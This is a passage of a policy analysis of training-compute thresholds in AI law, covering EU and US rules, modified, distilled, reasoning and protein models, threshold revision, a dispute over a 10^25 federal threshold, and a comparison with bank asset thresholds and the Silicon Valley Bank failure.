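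A third of the original training compute is a lot of retraining, and the Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach it. Much smaller changes can matter. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 percent on a standard test of mathematical reasoning after extra training that took about 2 percent of the original compute. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could also take far less than a third.

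The Commission shifts responsibility on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is hard if anyone can download the model. The one-third rule doesn't apply if the original developer retrains the model itself, because the Commission treats all of that developer's later work on the model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

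### Judging a modification by behaviour

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing what a model can do before and after the change. A tester would score both versions in the four areas listed in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*: attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between the versions is the sum of the sizes of the four differences, whether they are gains or losses.

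Suppose the original scores 3, 4, 3 and 4, and the modified version scores 3, 4, 3.5 and 5.5. The distance is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, which here is 1.5, because the sum counts changes in every area and successive changes in the same direction add up. If another round of training raised the last score by 0.5, the distance from the original would be 2.5.

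They also consider comparing the two versions answer by answer, with a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose both versions answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option on 75 percent of them. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) / 3, or about 65 percent, so κ is about 0.28. The two versions have the same test score but choose different options on 25 percent of the questions, a difference that comparing only their scores would not reveal.

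Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the capability scores because the Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do, and because the answer-by-answer measure depends heavily on which questions the tester picks. But capability scores can stay the same while a model's tendencies change. The distance between a model retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests and the original might be close to zero, so the preferred test could miss one of the modifications that regulators have most reason to worry about. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and leave measuring tendencies to future work.

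Testing a modified model's capabilities is also slower than counting compute, because the model has to exist first. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest experiments to find proxies that are easier to measure. Researchers would apply a common modification technique at different strengths to several models, measure how much each model's capabilities changed, and check whether the technique's strength predicted the change. A compute ratio might pass such a check. The Commission based its one-third figure on an expectation about how much models change, and its guidelines cite no such experiments. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose an alternative figure, because they regard the acceptable amount of change as a policy choice.

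### Distilled models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In one common method, the student trains on the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carries more information than the correct word alone. An early student called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, according to an analysis that Epoch AI published in 2025 with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter.

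The computation behind a student model includes its own training, the teacher model's training, and the generation of the teacher outputs that the student learns to imitate. In a hypothetical example, the teacher has 400 billion parameters, and the student has 40 billion and is trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Computation | Operations | In the EU total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
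| Running the teacher over the same text | 1.2 × 10^25 | Probably |
| Training the teacher, also on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |

The student's own training computation is far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total is above it if the computation used to run the teacher counts. The guidelines don't mention this computation when the teacher only supplies probabilities for existing text. However, they tell developers to count computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the only teacher computation they exclude is the teacher's own training. Erben and colleagues would also count the computation used to run the teacher.

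Even if a regulator knew every detail of the teacher's training, it would still face the problem Erben and colleagues see in deciding how much of that training compute to attribute to the student. Counting all of it would avoid the problem, but a tiny student of a very large teacher would then, absurdly, pass the threshold before its own training began.

The Commission's broad idea of a "model" may solve part of the problem. Its guidelines mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, and they treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. This could mean that a student model shares its teacher's classification if one company made both. The Commission doesn't say so directly, and this reading fits awkwardly with an annex that explains how to count a student's compute separately.

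The distillation clause in New York's original RAISE Act covered a student model based on which model it was distilled from, rather than trying to attribute the teacher's compute to it. The clause applied only if the student's own compute cost at least $5 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause covered models with less than a tenth of the compute that the Act otherwise required.

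The clause was simple to apply if one company trained both models. If a developer had trained its student model on answers from a competitor's model, a regulator would have needed evidence of where the answers came from, and much of that evidence might have been in the competitor's records.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This training takes little compute for the improvement it produces. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with reasoning training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Some of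 the gain came from letting the model think for longer.

Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, the first and largest stage. It thinks the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar result with R1-Zero. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 10 to 71 percent through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

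EU and California law both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so the problem is mostly that they give each of its operations the same weight as one in pre-training. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 9 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning on reasoning, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24. Another uses 1.1 × 10^25 for pre-training alone. Only the second model is above the EU threshold of 10^25, though the first is probably much better at science and mathematics.

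A legislature could count each operation of reasoning training several times, but nobody knows the right multiple. It would depend on the quality of both the pre-trained model and the reward models, the separate models that score its answers. The EU excludes reward model training from its compute total, although Epoch AI considers the quality of reward models decisive for the results of reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues proposed letting developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together used less than 20 percent of training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. By Epoch AI's estimate, o1's reasoning training would have qualified for that exemption.

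When the EU drafted the Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training used a tenth as much compute as pre-training, one more tenfold increase would bring it to the same amount. Growth at that pace can't continue for long after that, because reasoning training would soon need more chips than developers have. Most developers don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders have little basis for estimating how far the shift has gone by late 2026. If reasoning training does take most of the budget, total compute will no longer mainly measure pre-training, as it did when legislators chose the thresholds.

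A count of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to produce answers. A model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one can't, but the training compute is the same for both. Tools such as web search can also improve a model's results without more training.

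Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to run a model from thresholds aimed at developers, because most of it happens later, when customers use the model. They would count it when it is part of training, for example when a model generates attempts that it then learns from. This division is practical, since a developer can't know before training how long each customer will let the model work on a problem. But it means that training compute doesn't capture how the model's abilities vary with the amount of computation customers use.

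### Biological models

Some models are trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. They have less training data than large language models and need less compute to lead their field. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, therefore set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. The EU AI Act has no separate threshold for biological models.

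In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Scientists can use this to design new proteins, including for vaccines and treatments. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could also make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they describe their ratings as subjective and have not tested them experimentally. They also cite researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

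The legal argument that ESM3 is a general-purpose model starts from the Act's definition, which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks but doesn't mention language. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict structures and label functions, and other software can build on its results. Even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, exceeds the one billion mentioned in the preamble. Annex XIII also names biological sequences as a type of input and output.

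The argument against counting ESM3 as general-purpose is that all these tasks belong to one field. The preamble's examples of flexible models produce text, audio, images or video. ESM3 produces none of the outputs in the Commission's criterion, and the guidelines list models of physical systems among those outside the definition. The guidelines make an exception for such models if they perform a wide range of tasks, so ESM3 could conceivably still qualify. Qureshi and colleagues think the Act should cover ESM3 but conclude that, under the current guidelines, it doesn't appear to. That seems right. If the Commission won't treat a music generator that sings lyrics as general-purpose, it is hard to see why a protein model would qualify.

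Qureshi and colleagues also weaken their case with a compute figure that is probably wrong. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest ESM3, about ten times the EU's 10^23 criterion. But a model with 1.4 billion parameters would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for one pass through the 771 billion training tokens. The same formula gives about 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, so the published figure probably belongs to that version.

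If so, the largest ESM3 model would have been at about ten times the executive order's biological threshold, and the smallest at about one-fifteenth of it. Yet anyone can download the smallest version, while EvolutionaryScale controls access to the larger ones and filters their use. The version that is hardest to control would have fallen below even a threshold written for biology.

### Compute as a filter

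Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these examples but argue that a first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly. Erben and colleagues want the filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI lists the ways in which compute is becoming a worse measure, but still expects new capabilities to appear first in the models with the most compute.

This is a good answer for many distilled and reasoning models. A strong student model usually has a stronger teacher, which the threshold is likely to have covered already. Reasoning training works best on a model with extensive pre-training, so the leading reasoning models are likely to be far above the threshold anyway.

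Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold doesn't need to be lowered whenever a model below it turns out to pose systemic risk, because the Commission has the power to designate that model. It may be unclear, though, who should be held responsible for a modified model. If a company used less than a third of the original compute to modify it, the guidelines' criterion indicates that the company isn't a provider.

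Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission would have to accept that ESM3 is one before designating it. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read the definition more broadly, designate ESM3, and revise the guidelines to recognise models that are general within one field. None of this would require new legislation. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous specialised model directly, which would be more robust but take much longer.

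## Setting the compute threshold and revising it

A compute filter can pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models only while its threshold stays close to the compute used in the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold that suits one year's models soon becomes too low. The two thresholds in use, 10^26 in the United States and 10^25 in the EU, date from the last three months of 2023.

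### Where the two numbers came from

The Biden administration introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. No model on the market had used that much computation, so the threshold applied only to models not yet released. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the figure, but the administration used it again in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California, New York and Illinois later wrote it into their statutes.

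EU negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, and the AI Act became law the next year. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably wanted to cover models that matched the most advanced ones at the time. The largest 2023 model in Epoch AI's database was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, and outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 above 10^25 too. The European threshold was about a fifth of the largest run, and the American one was about twice that run. These levels suited their purposes, because the EU wanted to place duties on the leading models of the day, while the American order required reports about the next generation.

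The first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Leading models now use roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Developers rarely publish their totals, so this is a rough estimate at best. If it is about right, the American threshold has fallen from twice the compute of the largest training run to a tenth of it, and the European one from a fifth to a hundredth. California's 10^26 is now about as far below the largest runs as the EU's 10^25 was when negotiators chose it.

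### How many models each threshold covers

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations and 2 had used more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning took these counts from Epoch AI's estimates and forecast how they would grow by the end of 2028. They worked from the total supply of computation down to individual models:

1. They took 296 models released between 2017 and 2023 from Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database runs some months behind.
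2. They assumed that computation for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the historical rate for training, 6.3, and a rate of 3.4 from a detailed analysis of chip supply and data centres, which they gave three times the weight.
3. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for customers.
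4. They assumed that the year's largest run would take between 5 and 50 percent of all training compute.
5. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took 90 percent of it.
6. They drew models at random in each size class until the compute for that class ran out, and counted how many exceeded each threshold.

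Their 90 percent interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25, with a median of 165. For 10^26, the interval is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. The number of models added increases each year.

| Date | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Very few | None on the market |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| December 2026, interpolated | About 64 | About 10 |
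| End of 2028, forecast | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The figures for December 2026 are interpolated, assuming that each number grows by a steady percentage from the April 2025 count to the median forecast. The figure of 10 may be too low, since Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At a steady rate of growth between those dates, Epoch AI's projection implies between 56 and 106 models by the end of 2028, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Both figures are inside Kumar and Manning's interval, but both forecasts rest on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

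Other estimates vary far more. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007.

The database includes a model only if it is, for example, highly cited, expensive to train or widely used. Kumar and Manning therefore expect their median forecasts to be too low, especially for models far smaller than the largest ones. By 2028 most models just above 10^25 will be that much smaller, so the forecast for the EU threshold probably undercounts more.

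The EU could still regulate fewer models than forecast. The AI Act doesn't apply to a model available only in China, for example, and it may not apply to some image and video generators. But companies that heavily modify someone else's model can add to the total.

The forecast's assumption that the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year already looks doubtful. If they had grown that fast since Gemini Ultra, they would now use between 3 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 operations. A figure of 10^27 implies growth of a little under threefold a year. But slower growth in the largest runs doesn't necessarily mean fewer models above 10^25, because the number of those models depends mostly on how many companies can afford a run a hundredth of the size.

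### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also studied thresholds that move with the frontier. The simplest rule sets the threshold T at a tenth of the largest run so far, L:

T = L / 10

If the largest run is 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. When someone completes a run of 4 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26.

Under this rule, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. A rough calculation shows why the number barely changes. Suppose the largest run uses 20 percent of the year's training compute, and all models within a factor of ten of it together use 90 percent. If those models average 30 percent of the largest one's size, each uses 6 percent of the total, and 90 / 6 gives 15 models. Total compute doesn't enter the calculation, so it can grow a thousandfold without changing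 the result. A change in the structure of the industry would change the result. For example, if the largest run used only 10 percent of training compute, there would be 30 such models.

A steady 15 models a year is attractive to a regulator with a fixed staff. If the median forecast is right, a fixed threshold of 10^25 would bring in an average of about 37 new models a year between April 2025 and the end of 2028, and a threshold of 10^26 would bring in about 22.

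The weakness of a moving threshold is that it stops covering models at a fixed level of danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that training a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen takes 2.7 × 10^26 operations today, that better methods cut this to a third each year, and that the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year.

| Year | Largest run | Moving threshold | Fixed threshold | Compute needed for the dangerous ability |
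|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

At the start, both thresholds cover every model with the ability. Two years later, a developer could build such a model with about a fiftieth of the compute set by the moving threshold, or about a third of that set by the fixed one. To keep covering the ability, a threshold would have to fall to a third of its value every year, and it would then apply to a rapidly growing number of harmless models.

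Erben and colleagues raise practical objections to moving thresholds. A developer can't plan with confidence if a competitor's announcement may change its legal position during a training run. Leading companies could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose and when. A company that announced a run of 10^28 operations would raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt any rival below that from its duties. Erben and colleagues suggest that the trend across many large models would be a sturdier basis than a single run. The regulator could reduce both problems by following that trend and changing the threshold only on fixed dates.

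A legislature could also use two thresholds. The moving one would determine who has to pay for expensive evaluations, and a lower, fixed one would require a short notification, so that officials would at least know which smaller models exist.

### Reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it

Better algorithms are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, because they make the models below it more capable every year. In 2025, Erben and colleagues judged that compute was still growing faster than efficiency. They stressed how uncertain this was, because efficiency experiments at the largest scales cost too much for outsiders to run and breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. They named two developments that could undermine their approach, which were faster growth in efficiency and a shift to additional training on existing models that takes little compute.

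Evidence of such an acceleration came in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, here the company's own code. The evaluator METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

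More chips are very unlikely to explain this. Under a simple power law, a company that was quadrupling its compute every year would have to multiply it by 4^7, or about 16,000, every year to make the loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone. Better methods or better data must account for most of the change. The finding covers only one company and one kind of text, and a lower loss on code doesn't translate directly into a dangerous skill. But if other developers make similar gains, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2027 could be much more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2025.

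There are two reasons to set a higher threshold. First, society adapts. A model that can find flaws in software is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to repair those flaws, so an ability that justified close supervision in one year may not justify it three years later. Second, regulators have limited capacity. An office that can thoroughly examine 20 models a year gains little from a list of 165, and may examine all of them badly.

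Erben and colleagues found the case for raising the threshold stronger and advised the EU to move it from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They also suggested that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with technical experts, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so the largest runs roughly double between reviews, and each new threshold would have to allow for that growth. Officials would publish a likely range for future thresholds, because training usually takes two to six months and developers need to know whether their models will exceed the threshold when it ends.

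The advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 was premature. In April 2025, the change would have cut the number of models above the threshold from about 30 to 2, far fewer than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted to identify. By the end of 2026, a 10^26 threshold probably comes close to their target. This supports their case for frequent reviews more than their case for any particular number.

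Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends mainly on its purpose, which Erben and colleagues leave to policymakers. A threshold meant to give officials an early look at new abilities should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities supports the first purpose, but the harms the Act lists, such as damage to public health, fit the second better.

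Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so would also cover many old models. They would instead rely on the Commission's power to designate the few smaller models that matter, though faster gains in efficiency make those models harder to find.

### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the EU threshold and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts under a power the legislature has given it. It first consults experts from the member states. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

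This procedure is quick by legislative standards but slow for a review held twice a year. A change that the Commission adopted in January might not apply until July, when the next review would be due. The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold so far. The Center for Data Innovation still gave it as 10^25 at the end of August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

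Under California's SB 53, the compute threshold changes only if legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it. The state's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still reflect the technology, and recommend changes. Its first assessment is due by 1 January 2027.

A federal agency's power to revise a definition depends heavily on how Congress words the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, and the Commerce Department announced that the term meant models above 10^25 operations, a court would decide for itself whether that was the best reading. The Court added that Congress can explicitly give an agency the power to define a term,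 and that judges must then respect the agency's definition if it stays within the limits of that power.

Two other doctrines limit such a power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political significance. If an agency lowered a threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 and so brought hundreds of companies under the law, it could expect a challenge on this ground. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a fairly lenient test that the Court applied again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

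A drafter who wants a revisable threshold should state the initial number, who may change it, and what they must consider. For example, a statute could define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "or another amount that the Secretary sets by rule", and require the Secretary to consider training efficiency and the number of models covered. That wording gives a court much less to interpret. Changing the number through an ordinary federal rule requires public notice and comment, which often takes a year or more.

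Congress has yet to pass any such law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would use the same 10^26 threshold as California, according to the Center for Data Innovation. By early December 2026, the three leading proposals were the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. That regulator would be the natural body to hold the power to revise definitions. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it will grow eightfold in that time, so a threshold set at enactment could be badly out of date before anyone had to comply with it.

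### The dispute over 10^25 in Congress

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower federal threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic added that the compute needed to train dangerous models might fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

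The company turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of the post. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued, according to EconoTimes, that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

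Sacks is right about the distance from the frontier. The objection about start-ups is weaker if the bill keeps the financial test in Anthropic's framework, because a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt no matter how much compute it used.

"Eventually" is the more important word in the post. At the price that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and if the price halves every 2.1 years, they will cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028. Any company with $500 million of AI revenue could then meet the compute threshold with a modest customer-service model. The financial test would determine almost entirely which companies the law covers, so the law would apply to large AI businesses whether or not their models were among the most advanced.

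The cost argument also applies, to some extent, among the covered companies. Anthropic's framework would require a published safety framework, a risk report every six months and regular work with an independent evaluator. If these requirements cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would take 1 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.01 percent from one earning $50 billion.

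Anthropic wrote the draft, so the company, not a sponsor in Congress, defended it publicly. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the text translated the framework into legislative language and agreed that parts of it could improve. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft's "risk threshold" came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate such thresholds. This defence can't apply to the compute figure, since California's is ten times higher, but it fits the definition of catastrophic harm, which the framework takes from SB 53.

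Mowshowitz replies that risk thresholds were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and companies, which wanted them higher. Mowshowitz thinks incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have strengthened the case for lower ones. Sacks and the safety advocates both thought the draft's thresholds were wrong, but they were objecting to different thresholds. A legislator could accept both criticisms by raising the compute figure to cover fewer developers and lowering the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic for those still covered.

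Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. One of the safety advocates' complaints, which Hashim (2026) makes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, is that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. The June framework, by contrast, suggested that an agency might use rulemaking to keep guidance up to date. If a final bill also left the compute threshold to Congress, and Congress took five years to revisit it, fourfold annual growth would make the largest training runs about a thousand times bigger by then.

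## What asset-size thresholds did in bank regulation

Since 2010, American banking law has used a bank's total assets to decide which banks must follow the strictest rules, much as AI laws use training compute. Congress left the main threshold unchanged until 2018, then raised it fivefold. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold, failed in 2023, and officials still disagree about whether the change contributed.

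### Why regulators measure a bank by its assets

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. It never has enough cash to repay everyone at once, so even a bank with sound loans can fail if enough depositors withdraw their money at once. The damage can spread because other banks that lent to it lose money, its hurried sales push down the price of bonds that competitors also own, and depositors elsewhere start to worry about their own banks.

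A bank's assets are its loans, bonds, cash and other property. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a set of rules from an international group of bank supervisors, gives two reasons why size matters. Competitors can't quickly take over the work of a very large bank, and its failure does more damage to confidence in the whole financial system. The bank may also take more risks if investors expect a government rescue. Total assets are also a convenient measure because banks already report them every quarter under common accounting rules, and auditors check the annual accounts.

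A bank's total assets are a poor indicator of how its failure would spread. A threshold based only on assets would treat a $200 billion bank that lends to homeowners and relies on insured deposits the same as a bank of equal size that processes payments for hundreds of other banks.

### The American thresholds from 2010 to 2019

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, placed stricter standards on bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets (Federal Register, 2026). These standards include stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. They also include requirements for capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) and liquidity (cash and assets that the bank can sell quickly).

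In 2018, Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. The law let the Federal Reserve apply the standards at its discretion to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, according to the Fed's review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure. Most of the requirements disappeared for banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Nominal US GDP had grown by a little over a third since 2010, so adjusting for growth alone would have raised the threshold to about $69 billion. Most of the increase reflected a change in Congress's view of which banks needed strict rules.

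In 2019, the Fed used its discretion to adopt a "tailoring" rule that sorts large banks into four categories. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* describes the main dividing lines.

| Category | American banks in it |
|---|---|
| I | The eight global systemically important banks |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or at least $100 billion with $75 billion in cross-border activity |
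| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or at least $100 billion with $75 billion in non-bank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets |

This is still a fixed rule, but it is more complex than the $50 billion threshold. A bank with $150 billion in assets can move up a category because of its activities as well as its size.

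### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Its parent company's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, and the bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it needed more capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. It was then the second-largest bank failure in American history.

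Silicon Valley Bank's assets were more than four times the 2010 threshold but $41 billion below the 2018 one, which put it in Category IV. Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* describes two consequences. Category IV banks had stress tests only every two years, and Silicon Valley Bank had entered the category so recently that it had never had one. The 2019 rule also exempted these banks from a standard liquidity requirement unless they had at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding, which is mostly borrowing from financial firms and markets.

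That exemption depended on a different kind of funding from the ordinary deposits that endangered SVB. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94 percent of those deposits were uninsured. Federal officials ended up protecting deposits above the usual $250,000 insurance limit. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review, wrote that contagion from the failure had systemic consequences "not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework" (quoted in Blockworks, *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*).

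The threshold also took effect late for fast-growing banks. The Fed compares the $100 billion threshold with a bank's average assets over four quarters, so that a brief spike doesn't change the bank's legal position. If a bank has $70 billion, $85 billion, $110 billion and $130 billion at the end of four successive quarters, its average is just under $99 billion. It therefore remains legally below the threshold, although its current assets are 30 percent above it.

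### Did the threshold or the supervisors fail?

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review blames Silicon Valley Bank's managers and directors, and also finds that supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses and did too little about those they found. Its fourth finding is that tailoring and a shift towards less assertive supervision made effective oversight harder by lowering standards and increasing complexity. According to the review, stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", in a passage quoted by regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

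Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, blames supervision alone. In September 2026, she presented preliminary findings from a review by the consulting firm Starling. According to Once, the review found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before the failure. Examiners thought it was safer for them personally to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Bowman said the tailoring mandate had not caused the delays.

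Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new review an attempt to rewrite history and accused Bowman of hiring partisan friends. The Fed has not released the full report, so outsiders can't check how Starling ruled out tailoring as a cause. The two sides also disagree about how to read an earlier review by the Fed's Inspector General. The law firm Davis Polk considers it more independent and less rushed than Barr's account. A letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee website says both reviews faulted the 2019 rule.

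There is good evidence that supervisors had enough information to act. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks. But the threshold also affected supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another part of the 2023 review, notes that the bank got fewer examination resources because it was in the lowest category. The category may therefore explain some of the slowness that Bowman attributes to supervisors.

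Starling's explanation also supports stricter fixed rules more strongly than Bowman acknowledges. If examiners are reluctant to act, a liquidity requirement that applies automatically is more valuable because it doesn't depend on their willingness to impose it. The best argument against this is that the review itself doubts such requirements would have saved the bank.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

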